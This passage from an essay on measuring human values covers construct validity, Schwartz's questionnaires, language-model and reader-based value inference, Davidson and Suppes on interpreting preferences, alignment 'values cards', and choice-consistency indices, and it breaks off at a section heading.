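Scores must be reliable to correlate strongly with anything, but reliable scores may still measure the wrong thing, as the overtime example shows. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed this problem in 1955 with the idea of construct validity. They were concerned with traits that have no accepted measure to check a test against. Borsboom explains in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* that they took the meaning of a theoretical term to come from a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect it to other concepts.

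A network for duty might predict that dutiful nurses cover shifts even without extra pay, that their friends describe them as conscientious, and that duty is unrelated to vocabulary. A researcher then checks whether scores on the duty test agree with other measures of duty and differ from measures of other traits. When a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theory of duty may be wrong, or the study may have been a poor test of either.

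Such checks are only as strict as the theory behind them. Borsboom thinks psychologists' nomological networks are so loose that "nomological sketchwork" would be a better name. A theory that predicts only that duty goes with other good qualities would fit almost any set of small positive correlations.

### How Schwartz's questionnaires work

The best-known instruments of this kind for values come from Schwartz, who derived his list of values from universal needs. In his older survey, people rate 56 values, such as social justice, as guiding principles in their lives. People with little schooling found this difficult, so he developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes people without mentioning values. One portrait describes someone who likes having new ideas and doing things in an original way. Respondents rate how much this person is like them on a six-point scale from "very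 much like me" to "not like me at all", and a closer match counts towards self-direction. Schwartz reports that his team simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood it. His version for the European Social Survey has 21 portraits and takes five or six minutes.

Some people say that nearly every portrait is like them, while others rarely go above the middle of the scale. Researchers can correct for this by centring, which means subtracting each person's average answer from all their answers. Here are two imaginary nurses, with 6 as the highest answer:

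| | Helping others | Safety | Excitement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A, answers | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Nurse B, answers | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Both nurses, centred | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Schwartz defends the correction by arguing that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so what matters is how important a value is to someone relative to their other values. More often, researchers leave the answers unchanged and control for each person's average in the statistical analysis.

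Centring removes a person's habit of rating everything high or low, but it may also remove a real difference. If nurse A does care more than nurse B about all three things, the centred scores won't show it. And because centred scores add up to zero, a nurse who comes to care more about excitement will get a lower score for safety, even if safety matters to them as much as before.

Subtracting each person's average rating also makes values look more opposed than they are. If people's ratings of ten values were unrelated and equally variable, the subtraction alone would make every pair correlate at −1/9, or about −0.11. Schwartz's theory predicts that some values conflict, so some of its apparent support could come from the subtraction. Not all of it can, because the subtraction doesn't favour particular pairs. Among Israeli students, self-direction on the portrait questionnaire correlated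 at −0.47 with security on the older survey, after correction for each student's average on both.

In the same study, alpha for the portrait questionnaire ranged from 0.37 for tradition to 0.79 for hedonism. Schwartz attributes the low figures to the questionnaire having only two to four portraits for each value, chosen to cover different aspects of it. The portraits for power, for example, cover both wealth and authority. Three near-identical questions about wealth would raise alpha but make the questionnaire a worse measure of power. Results were better when people retook the questionnaire, with their first and second scores correlating at 0.66 to 0.88 after two weeks in Israel and 0.62 to 0.82 after six weeks in Germany.

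The study also compared the two questionnaires value by value. Correlations between the two scores for the same value ranged from 0.44 for conformity to 0.70 for stimulation. Each was higher than either score's correlation with any different value on the other questionnaire. This is good evidence of the kind Cronbach and Meehl asked for. But both questionnaires are self-reports, so a nurse who wants to seem dutiful could exaggerate on both. Schwartz cites research in Finland and Israel in which people who tend to present themselves favourably were no more likely to call values important. That makes deliberate self-flattery less of a worry, though people can also be sincerely mistaken about themselves.

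### Values read from text

Studying what people write avoids some of these problems, because nobody has to ask them about their values. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, applied language models to 791 blogs. One model broke each blog into short statements of how the blogger saw things, such as a wish to do well in an exam. Another, which they trained themselves, classified each statement as supporting or opposing a value. The blogger's score for that value was the average over all relevant statements.

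The classifier classified about 90 per cent of 200 test items correctly, but the evidence that the scores describe the bloggers is weaker. About 87 per cent of the individual classifications agreed with the blogger's overall score, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign of stability. However, both men and women had positive average scores for nine of the ten values. If most statements support most values whoever writes them, agreement would be high even if the bloggers hardly differed.

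Ye and colleagues also compared their scores with those from an established dictionary method, which counts words associated with each value. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09 for matching groups of values. They argue that the dictionary scores text wrongly, for instance by counting "money" towards power when the writer has handed money they found to the police. They may be right, but if the dictionary is that poor, agreement with it would be weak evidence for the new method.

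Earlier research had found that men give more priority than women to five values, including power and achievement, and that women give more to benevolence and universalism. The blog scores differed in the expected direction for all seven, which is their best result. But the differences were small, and could have arisen because men and women tend to write about different topics. No blogger filled in a questionnaire, so we can't tell whether the scores match what individual bloggers would say they value.

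In *EAVIT*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared questionnaire answers with text written by GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 the survey answers of 20 real people and had it write opinions on 20 social topics as each person might. Their system then recovered the survey answers with 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 71 per cent for the better of two ways of asking GPT-4o directly. This is evidence that one model can detect values that another was asked to put into a text, but real people often write about things that have little to do with their values.

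In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a bot for a month, writing about 159 messages each on average. A language model then predicted their answers to a 57-item portrait questionnaire from these conversations. The predictions agreed moderately with the answers overall but overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition, possibly because people talk to a chatbot about their own plans and seldom mention customs they take for granted. Thirteen of the 20 ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values, but this is better evidence that the results were persuasive than that they were correct.

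### Posts, readers and web traffic

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes reading values from text as harder than measuring them by self-report, since even trained readers agree only moderately. Most of the evidence on readers comes from *Whose Values?* by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026). They trained 1,079 people in Schwartz's 19 values and had each person rate how strongly 30 posts from the social network X expressed each value. They compared the ratings by rank correlation, which is 1 when two people put the values in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.

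| Comparison with one reader's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.165 |
| Another reader | 0.201 |
| Average of the other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after training on posts that readers agreed about | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual reader | 0.334 |

The figures are low partly because most posts express few values, so a small change in one rating can reorder many of them. But readers also disagreed about what posts expressed. All of them saw universal concern in a post saying that not every disability is visible, but only some saw humility. For eight of the 19 values, readers who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in posts.

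A psychometrician could treat each reader's ratings as a noisy indicator and average them. The average agreed with individual readers better than another single reader did. Epstein and colleagues object that the disagreement isn't just noise, because readers legitimately understand posts and values differently. Their adjusted model supports this, because it used 25 extra ratings from each reader to predict some of the disagreement, which it couldn't have done if the disagreement were all random error. Even a perfect version of this model would only measure which values readers see in a post, so finding out what the author values would take a further step.

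Web traffic is even less direct. In *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*, Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017) recorded how long 7,633 American adults spent on each website on a computer, or on each website and app on a phone, over a month. They used these records to try to predict whether each person would score above or below the median for each value on the portrait questionnaire. The records predicted demographic facts such as age and gender well, but values less well, and Kalimeri and colleagues concluded that such results are "still far from unveiling individuals' psychological fabric".

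The records contained the name of each site but not the page. A nurse who often visits a newspaper's site might be reading about hospital funding or doing the crossword. The labels from the questionnaire were also imprecise, so no set of records could predict them perfectly, however much it contained about people's values. Alpha was only 0.60 for tradition, and splitting people at the median treats someone just above it the same as someone far above it.

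### Whether new measures can correct questionnaires

*Value Portrait* (2025) describes the traditional way to develop new value items, which is to check that they correlate as expected with an existing questionnaire. Such a measure may be cheaper or easier to use. But every disagreement with the questionnaire counts as an error in the new measure, and a measure that matched the questionnaire perfectly would reproduce its mistakes.

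A third measure makes correction possible. Suppose nurses' questionnaire scores for duty correlate at 0.30 with scores from their messages and at 0.35 with ratings by their friends, while the message scores and the friends' ratings correlate at 0.42. The same calculation as for the covered shifts gives loadings of 0.5 for the questionnaire, 0.6 for the messages and 0.7 for the friends' ratings. The messages would then be a better measure of duty than the questionnaire, even though the two agree poorly.

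As before, this depends on the errors being unrelated. Friends and messages may both reflect what a nurse is willing to show other people, and that shared error would make the questionnaire look less accurate than it is. Researchers would need measures whose errors have different causes, taken from the same people. Kalimeri and colleagues could check their predictions of values only against the questionnaire, and Ye and colleagues had no questionnaire at all, so neither could make this comparison.

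### Whether the trait has to exist

These calculations assume that a nurse's duty is a real trait, which the measures can get wrong. Borsboom calls this view realism. Realists hold that a trait exists whether or not anyone measures it and that it causes what we observe, while empiricists treat it as a useful fiction that summarises the observations. In 2004 Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden took a firmly realist position, arguing that a test is valid only if the trait exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

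The factor model fits realism well. If duty were only a name for the three indicators, it would be odd to say that each one measures duty with error. Yet many useful scores are just summaries. Socio-economic status, for example, combines income, education and occupation, and few people think it is a hidden cause of all three. If duty is also a summary, leaving out late stays changes what "duty" means, whereas on the realist view it only makes the estimate less precise.

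Correlations can also arise without a common cause. Staying late may lead colleagues to ask a nurse to cover shifts. The factor model could fit these data well, so good fit does not establish that the trait exists. An intervention would be more informative. If the hospital sends everyone home on time and nurses then cover fewer shifts, staying late was probably causing some of the covering. If they cover as many as before, a common cause becomes more plausible.

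Finding factors is even weaker evidence when the method would produce them from almost any data. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 language models with 21 prompts that gave them different values to express, and extracted five factors from the resulting scores, including risk-taking and rule-following. It used principal component analysis, which compresses correlated scores into fewer numbers regardless of why they correlate. The five factors may be a convenient summary, but extracting them this way doesn't show that anything inside the models corresponds to them.

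Schwartz's ten values are also awkward for a realist, because if they are arbitrary divisions of a continuum, they can hardly be ten separate causes. A realist could instead say that the continuum, or the set of motives behind it, is real. A score for security would then summarise a region of the continuum, and researchers would need a reason to average the answers other than that security caused them.

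### Combining psychometrics with axiom tests

Vessonen argues in *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement* that psychometric models can help with the question of scale. A representation theorem does not establish whether its conditions hold for actual people, but some psychometric models can provide evidence about this.

Vessonen's example is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. Each person has a level θ of the trait, each statement has a difficulty β, and the probability P that the person agrees with the statement satisfies

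ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − β.

A nurse with a duty level of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of agreeing with a statement of difficulty 0 and a 50 per cent chance of agreeing with one of difficulty 1. For a nurse with a duty level of 0, the chances are 50 and 27 per cent.

The right-hand side adds a number for the person to a number for the statement, which is the structure Luce and Tukey's theorem describes. Probabilities that follow the model always pass the double cancellation test. To check the fit, a researcher can group nurses by estimated duty, then compare the number in each group who agree with each statement to the number the model predicts. Vessonen concludes that a good fit is evidence for an interval scale.

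Passing the check is only evidence, because the check tests several assumptions at once. Michell's objection also still applies, since the distances depend on the assumed shape of the curve that relates duty to agreement. But the Rasch model could at least fail the check, whereas averaging the answers, as researchers do with Schwartz's questionnaires, doesn't test whether the steps are equal. Vessonen accepts that scores without such support can still predict well, but thinks there is less reason to call them measurements.

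Some philosophers think the two approaches are incompatible, because they take representational theory to apply only to relations we can observe directly, such as one rod being longer than another. Vessonen replies that the theory's founders allowed researchers to infer such relations from data. This seems reasonable, since the experimenters who measured utility had to infer indifference from a series of choices.

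### The case against construct validation

A Rasch scale with equal steps could still measure something other than the intended trait, such as fear of the ward manager. Vessonen relies on construct validation to establish which trait a scale measures. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016), a paper on measures of well-being, the philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron questioned whether it can. They think its logic is defensible in principle, because researchers are supposed to weigh many kinds of evidence together. But they object that in practice psychologists rely on a narrow range of evidence, mostly statistical, and avoid theories of what well-being is.

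The same complaint applies to values. Suppose a duty questionnaire asks whether the nurse would report a senior doctor's mistake. The answers may correlate poorly with answers to the other questions, because reporting a senior doctor takes courage as well as duty. A psychologist who wants a higher alpha would drop the question. But many people would say that duty requires reporting the mistake, and the remaining questions might measure little more than obedience.

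A defender of construct validation can reply that philosophers disagree about duty and well-being too, so waiting for an agreed theory would postpone measurement indefinitely. People built useful thermometers long before they had a good theory of heat, and used the results to improve the theory. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants the theory settled first, but a less convincing defence of dropping the question about the doctor, because early users of thermometers did not discard readings just because those readings differed from the rest.

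Schwartz has a better defence, since he chose his portraits to fit a theory and kept varied ones even though this lowered alpha. But his theory is mainly about which goals people have and how those goals conflict. A nurse might truthfully say that doing what is expected is important to them, and mean only that they dread being blamed. Whether the nurse values duty depends on what we mean by valuing something, which we can't learn from more correlations.

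## Values as reasons that must be interpreted

A nurse who values duty and one who only fears blame may work the same shifts and get the same questionnaire scores. People who hold the last of the five positions say that these nurses differ in their reasons. They think behaviour shows nothing about anyone's values until someone has interpreted it by working out what the person believed, what they wanted and what they thought they were doing.

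The simplest argument for this is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the example of Romeo, who finds Juliet in her tomb, believes she is dead, and poisons himself. Juliet has only taken a sleeping potion and will soon wake, so Romeo could have had a life with her. If people prefer what they choose to whatever else they could have had, then Romeo preferred death to life with Juliet, when in fact he preferred life with her.

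As with Sen's last apple, an economist can reply by redescribing the options, here as a choice between death and life without Juliet. This gives the right preference, but only because the description now includes one of Romeo's beliefs. Drinking the poison doesn't show what he believed, since a man who knew that Juliet was alive and wanted to die anyway would have drunk it too. We learn what people believe mainly from what they do and say, which also depends on what they want.

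Davidson, Suppes and Siegel had used their ZOJ and ZEJ dice to get round this circle for small sums of money. Frank Ramsey had worked out the idea in 1926. Once an experimenter has used bets on the dice to measure how much a person values various outcomes, they can use those values to infer the person's other beliefs. If someone is indifferent between an outcome worth 3 and a ticket that gives an outcome worth 10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, they must think the chance of rain is 0.3. Davidson later concluded that the method assumed much of what he had hoped to discover.

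### What Davidson took the experiments to show

Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) contains two essays from the 1970s, "Psychology as Philosophy" and "Hempel on Explaining Action", that look back on this work. "Psychology as Philosophy" points out that Ramsey's theory predicts nothing unless people's beliefs and values stay the same while someone measures them. Davidson and Merrill Carlsmith tested whether they stay the same. People chose between every pair in a small set of options, then repeated these choices in a series of later sessions. The options were too complicated for people to remember their earlier choices, and the experimenters paid out only at the end, so nobody could learn from wins and losses.

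Davidson and Carlsmith looked for circular choices and found that they became steadily rarer. After six sessions, everyone was close to perfectly consistent. Just making choices had changed later choices, which a theory of fixed preferences cannot explain. Davidson also found that almost no circles remained when he combined all the sessions and counted the option a person chose more often as the one they preferred. People seemed to have had consistent values from the start and to have become better at acting on them. He could not find a formal theory to explain this, and gave up experimental psychology.

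The second finding is less puzzling than Davidson thought. If people have a steady ranking and make random slips, their majority choices will usually follow the ranking. The totals are also weak evidence about how people chose at first, because they include the late sessions, when choices were nearly consistent. Adding up only the early sessions would have been a better test.

Davidson instead concluded that it is easy to interpret choices as consistent. We say an inconsistency was only apparent if it fades without any feedback, and we dismiss the exceptions as slips when someone usually picks A over B.

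"Hempel on Explaining Action" illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Almost everyone they asked preferred $400 for certain to an even chance of $1,000. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, this implies that $400 has more than half the utility of $1,000. But almost everyone also preferred a 1 in 10 chance of $1,000 to a 1 in 5 chance of $400, which implies that $400 has less than half the utility of $1,000.

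Tversky noted that the contradiction disappears if we describe the outcomes differently. Someone who gambles and wins nothing when they could have had $400 for certain may also mind having missed a sure gain, which would make winning nothing worse in the first choice than in the second. Davidson concluded that we can treat such experiments as tests of whether people maximise expected utility, but that we can just as plausibly assume that they do and treat the experiments as tests of our methods for finding out what they prefer.

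### Attributing beliefs, wants and meanings together

Suppose a researcher offers someone an apple and a pear, and the person points to the apple. A researcher who writes down "chose the apple" assumes that the person meant to point at it, meant the pointing to express a choice, and believed it was an apple. The person may have wanted the largest fruit, or the best one, and believed they were pointing to it. Davidson thought we can't in general establish such fine differences in belief without understanding what the person says.

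But understanding speech raises the same difficulty. Lepore and Ludwig, in *Davidson*, explain that a speaker accepts a sentence as true because of both what they think it means and what they believe. A patient whose language nobody on the ward knows might say the same word whenever rain hits the window. The word may mean "rain", or it may mean "sunshine" and the patient wrongly believes every time that the sun is out. We reject the second reading because it makes the patient absurdly mistaken.

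Davidson thought every interpreter has to proceed like this. We start by assuming that a speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right by our own standards, and only then can we identify particular mistakes. He applied the same idea to choices, comparing the assumption that people are rational to the assumption that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second longer than a third, the first is longer than the third. If that failed, it would be unclear what it meant to measure length with numbers. Likewise, if someone's choices showed no coherent pattern at all, we would have no grounds for saying they preferred anything.

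He inferred from this that no strict laws can connect what people want with what they do. People who want an acorn omelette will generally eat one if they can and "no other desire overrides", but we can't tell in advance whether another desire will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* points out that what someone does is also part of our evidence for whether they wanted the omelette. In physics, by contrast, we can establish that a body is in a vacuum before we drop it.

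A further problem is that people can have one reason for an action but do it for another. A nurse who cares about colleagues and needs money may take a shift only for the money. Even a complete list of the nurse's values would not show which one led the nurse to take the shift. Davidson held that a reason explains an action only if it causes the action in the right way, and he doubted that anyone could state precisely what the right way is.

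Davidson's account also limits what explanations of individual actions can contribute to a value postulate. He says that if we learn President Ford compromised on an energy bill to please voters, we learn a lot about Ford but almost nothing about people in general. He does allow for general knowledge about how long desires last and what changes them. Schwartz's claim that hardship makes people value security more is knowledge of this kind.

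### Suppes's reply

Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, agrees that psychology does not reduce to physics, but rejects most of the contrasts Davidson draws between them. Davidson said that physics can aim at a closed system of deterministic laws, whereas psychology cannot, because much that affects the mind is not mental. Suppes replies that modern physics is statistical at its foundations and often studies systems open to outside influences. In quantum mechanics, measuring a system disturbs it, much as Davidson and Carlsmith's questions changed the choices they were meant to record. Even in classical mechanics, the motion of three bodies under gravity has no satisfactory deterministic solution.

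Davidson also thought that the language of belief and desire sets psychology apart because it is intensional, meaning that it matters how we describe a thing. A nurse can expect a visit from the night manager without expecting one from the hospital's best chess player, even if they are the same person. Suppes, however, finds intensional statements throughout physics. Statements about probability are intensional, and Ernest Rutherford wrote about what "we should expect" when he described his experiments on radioactivity in 1900.

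Davidson argued that anyone with beliefs must understand that a belief can be false, and must therefore have language. Suppes disagrees. He says that a dog waiting at the door expects its owner, and that a monkey reaching for a banana with a stick believes that the stick will reach. This ordinary way of talking about animals could be mistaken, but it is harder to dismiss his point that babies learn what they can and can't safely attempt as soon as they crawl, long before they have any idea of truth.

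Suppes also claims that psychology already has serious statistical laws. In one model of how children learn simple mathematical concepts, a child who has not yet learned the concept answers correctly with probability p, and has a probability c of learning it after each trial. After that, the child always answers correctly. The probability of a correct answer on trial n is therefore

P<sub>n</sub> = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)<sup>n−1</sup>.

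If p is 0.5 and c is 0.2, the share of correct answers should rise from 50 per cent to 60 and then 68. The model uses the same two numbers to predict when children make their last mistake. A sixth should make no mistakes, and another sixth should make their only mistake on the first trial. So the model makes many predictions that could fail, even though nobody observes the moment of learning.

Finally, Suppes argues that researchers can test theories of choice without interpreting speech. Davidson had worried that someone who takes an apple over another fruit might be choosing it because it is red or on the left. Suppes answers that this is an ordinary problem of experimental design. A researcher can swap the fruits round or use a green apple, just as a physicist rules out other causes for a particle's track. Many experiments have measured which foods and sugar solutions animals prefer, although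 animals can't explain their choices. Suppes would welcome a complete theory of how people understand instructions, but he calls such completeness "science made in heaven and not on earth" and points out that physicists have no complete theory of what they do with their apparatus either.

### Which of Davidson's claims survive

Suppes is right about physics, and his examples show that creatures can have simple beliefs and preferences without speech, but they don't quite refute Davidson's view of laws. Davidson said that he was not attacking psychology, and accepted that meteorology is less precise than much research on perception. He argued that we attribute attitudes partly by asking what would be reasonable, which we never ask about the weather. The learning model avoids this difficulty because the experimenter knows the right answer to every question, but nobody has a set of right answers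 about what a nurse values.

Davidson's claim about language holds best for complicated values. Swapping two fruits can show whether a person cares about colour or position. But to find out whether a nurse cares about honesty or only about not being caught, a researcher needs situations that the nurse understands in a particular way, and usually someone has to explain them to the nurse. Suppes suggests that Davidson might reasonably have limited his claim to an important class of decisions.

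The claim that rationality is a precondition of having beliefs and desires needs weakening too. Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, shows that in the 1950s Davidson and Suppes instead treated rationality as a simplification, like the physicist's frictionless plane, that makes the problem manageable and that evidence can correct. Lee argues that the Carlsmith experiment gave no good reason to abandon this view, since people becoming more consistent with practice is some evidence for the simplification. Later experiments found people breaking the particular rules of rationality that Davidson had assumed, yet psychologists went on describing their preferences. We probably can't attribute values to someone whose behaviour makes no sense at all, but no single rule seems indispensable.

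Suppes's reply does not weaken Hausman's point that we cannot infer what Romeo wanted without knowing what he believed. But we can test an interpretation of Romeo's actions. Friar Laurence sent him a letter explaining the potion, and it never arrived. If Romeo killed himself because he thought Juliet was dead, he would have waited for her to wake if he had read the letter. We therefore have to interpret behaviour, but evidence can show that an interpretation is wrong.

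### Preferences built from reasons

The recent form of this position comes mainly from AI researchers. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to treating preferences as the basic facts about what people want. A preference leaves out why one option ranks above another, and without the reason we can't tell how the person would rank options they have never faced. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct preferences from "thick" concepts such as helpfulness, honesty and health, which both describe a thing and evaluate it.

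They propose a model of decisions with three stages. Applied to the nurse, it might work like this:

1. **Evaluate.** The nurse judges each shift separately for how much it would help colleagues, how safe the ward is and how well it pays.
2. **Commensurate.** The nurse combines these judgements as far as possible, perhaps by rejecting any unsafe ward and ranking the rest by how much help they need.
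3. **Decide.** The nurse picks a shift using the resulting ranking, which may have gaps.

People don't have to go through all this every time, because the result can become a habit. Gaps in a person's preferences matter because a utility function can't represent them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democracy where one risks poverty and a secure life without political freedom. A person may prefer neither without finding them equally good. One sign of this is that slightly better pay in the democracy doesn't settle the choice, whereas any improvement would settle it if the two options were exactly equal.

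This model describes the nurse's thinking better than a single number does, but it is harder to refute. A researcher who is free to assume any evaluations and any rule for combining them can fit almost any rota. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may reveal too little about the concepts behind them. They suggest that language models could help, because these models have learned from text how people use words such as "helpful".

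Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that we need such concepts even to decide which choices to study, because a researcher could ask about endless pairs of options. To learn whether someone values integrity, a researcher might ask whether they would keep a promise under pressure, but has to understand integrity to think of that question. The biscuit test for Sen's dinner guest depended on a similar guess. This is a strong argument for starting with an interpretation, though it doesn't make the interpretation correct.

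### Asking people what they attend to

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) turn the position into a procedure. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something the person cherishes.

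They make this definition precise by asking what people pay attention to when choosing. In a talk with the same title, Klingefjord (2024) used honesty as an example. One person trying to be honest notices whether the words feel right in their body. Another watches for ways listeners might take the words too strongly, and a third checks the evidence. All three would say they value honesty, but Klingefjord counts these as three different values.

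The procedure, which the team tried on 500 Americans, goes as follows:

1. The participant picks one of three messages that a chatbot might receive. One is from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one is from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and one asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The participant says what the chatbot should consider when it replies.
2. An interviewer, which is itself a language model (GPT-4), asks what the participant attends to when making choices of that kind. If the answer is a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asks what good thing the rule protects. If the participant gets stuck, it asks for a story from their own life or about someone they admire.
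3. The interviewer checks that the participant cares about attending to these things in themselves and not just as a means to something else.
4. The model writes the results on a "values card", which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant edits the card until satisfied.
5. The participant reads three stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one card's value to another's, and says whether that person became wiser.

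If most participants who judge a move from one card to another call it wiser, the team links the two cards for that kind of situation, and it calls the resulting network a moral graph. Half the participants finished within 15 minutes, 97 per cent produced a card, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 links. A card is a claim about what one person values, but a link records what people judge to be wise, so even a well-supported link would not show that anyone lives by either value.

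### Whether anyone else can check the results

Klingefjord and colleagues' evidence that the cards are accurate comes mainly from participants' own judgement. About 89 per cent felt that the process represented them well. Those who began with ideological statements were just as likely as others to say that the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. But few people would reject a well-written card saying that they want to help a frightened girl find people she can trust. A stricter test would show participants their own card next to a stranger's card about the same message, and ask which better described how they choose. If they often picked the stranger's, their approval of their own card would be weak evidence of its accuracy.

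Another result is ambiguous for the same reason. Participants saw a selection of cards and marked those that would be wise to apply to the message they had chosen. They approved 38.2 per cent of the cards written for that message and 38.3 per cent of those written for the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are so agreeable that people would approve them in any situation. The software had also already favoured cards similar to the participant's own.

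The interviewer may influence the answers too. Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations with a language model, it becomes hard to separate what people would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accept. They are criticising methods that record values as free text, but the problem applies equally to an interview in which a model asks the questions and drafts the card. The stories about wisdom have a similar weakness, because the team had GPT-4 write them to make the change look like a gain. Telling some participants the same story in reverse would show how much of their agreement came from the writing. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the method, and Edelman and colleagues describe approaches of this kind as "still mostly theoretical".

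In his reply to Davidson, Suppes doubted that people can explain their most important decisions, and called the belief that they can "a fantasy of rationality". If he is right, even a sincere person questioned by an excellent interviewer may describe criteria that they never use.

A card is easier to check than a word like "duty" because it describes what a person pays attention to, and attention often leaves traces. Suppose a nurse's card says that before volunteering they look for shifts nobody else can cover. The hospital's computer records can show whether the nurse opens the staffing list first, and the rota can show whether they volunteer more often when the list has gaps. A second interviewer could question the nurse again without seeing the card, then compare the results. Colleagues could try to pick out the nurse's card from several others. Any of these checks could show that the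 card is wrong, whatever the nurse says about it.

It is harder to check that the nurse cares about the gaps for their own sake, as the definition requires, because a nurse who fears blame might study the staffing list just as carefully. The hospital could ask for volunteers in a way that hides who has seen the request, and a nurse who feared only blame should then stop looking for gaps. This test works only if the nurse believes nobody will find out who saw the request, so the researcher has to establish that belief first.

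## Whether people's choices are consistent enough to measure

Every check on the nurse's values, whether it uses rotas, staffing lists or a second interview, assumes that the nurse would do much the same again in the same circumstances. Measuring those values on a scale also requires that the nurse's choices not be circular, because no utility function fits someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Few people meet that standard over a long series of choices. How well their values can be measured depends on how far they fall short, and on whether they have a steady ranking and sometimes depart from it by mistake, or have no steady ranking.

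### Grading inconsistency

Afriat's theorem only sorts shoppers into consistent and inconsistent, so in the early 1970s he added an index that grades them. Suppose we shrink every budget to a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and say that the shopper rejected a bundle only if it would have fitted the smaller budget:

p<sub>t</sub>·x<sub>s</sub> ≤ e(p<sub>t</sub>·x<sub>t</sub>).

The index is the largest fraction e of the budget, up to 1, at which the purchases satisfy the axiom. Each week, the shopper who contradicted themselves over bread and milk spent $10 and passed over a bundle costing $8. When e is 0.9, both rejected bundles cost less than the reduced budget of $9, so the contradiction remains. When e is 0.8, each costs exactly the reduced budget, so the shopper could be indifferent between them. The index is therefore 0.8.

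Economists usually read this as waste, since the shopper could have done as well while spending up to 20 per cent less. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends a reading of this kind and mentions another, in which the shopper can't tell similar bundles apart. Both readings assume that the shopper has a ranking and strays from it, but the score can be calculated even for a person who has no ranking.

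That is why a high score means little until we know what random choices would have scored. Suppose the shopper in the two-week bread and milk example divides the $10 at random each week. They contradict themselves only if they spend less than a third of the money on the cheaper good in both weeks, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. A shopper with no preferences would therefore pass eight times out of nine, so the test has almost no power, meaning that it would rarely catch someone choosing at random. A test has no power at all if the shopper spends everything and can afford more of both goods in one week than in the other, because then no pair of purchases can break the axiom. Researchers increase power by offering many budgets that cross one another, and they measure it by simulating random choices from the same budgets.

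### A Dutch panel and a Chinese supermarket

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known large test, with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person chose 25 times how to split points between two accounts. The computer then picked one account at random, and the person kept only the points in it. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from choice to choice, so the budgets crossed often.

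The average consistency index was 0.881, or about 12 per cent waste. People with low incomes wasted 3.3 percentage points more than people with high incomes, and older people wasted 5.1 points more than younger ones. Among households with similar incomes, education and family circumstances, those in which the person who handled the finances scored one standard deviation higher for consistency in the experiment had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. Controlling for the household's income in earlier years hardly changed the estimate.

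Choi and colleagues conclude that the index captures a general ability to make good decisions, which is about how well people choose rather than what they want. Someone who puts every point in the same account scores a perfect 1, even when that account is more expensive and the other is equally likely to pay. When Choi and colleagues added a test that penalises this kind of mistake, the average score fell to 0.733. Wealth could also be a cause of high scores rather than a result, since people with savings get more practice at dividing money between accounts.

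If consistency were a general ability, people who choose consistently in an experiment should also do so in a shop. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They compared two years of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases with the same customer's 22 experimental choices, which were like those in the Dutch study. The average consistency index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. Power was adequate by the usual standard, since only 1.5 per cent of simulated random choosers scored above 0.9 on the experiment's budgets and 6.2 per cent on the supermarket's. But customers' scores in the experiment were uncorrelated with their scores in the supermarket.

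Chen and colleagues also ran a harder test. They kept each person's budgets but shuffled that person's spending shares among them, thousands of times. In the experiment, 77 per cent of people were clearly more consistent in their real choices than in the shuffled ones. In the supermarket data only 23 per cent were, so most of the high scores there would have been about the same if the purchases had happened in a different order.

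This means that the supermarket records, which are the closest of these data to ordinary life, contain much less evidence of stable preferences than an average of 0.946 suggests. The other 77 per cent of shoppers may still have had stable tastes. A customer who spends roughly 60 per cent of the budget on meat every month is hard to tell from a shuffled version of the same customer, even though one common kind of utility function predicts a fixed share.

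### One pair of bets, two rankings

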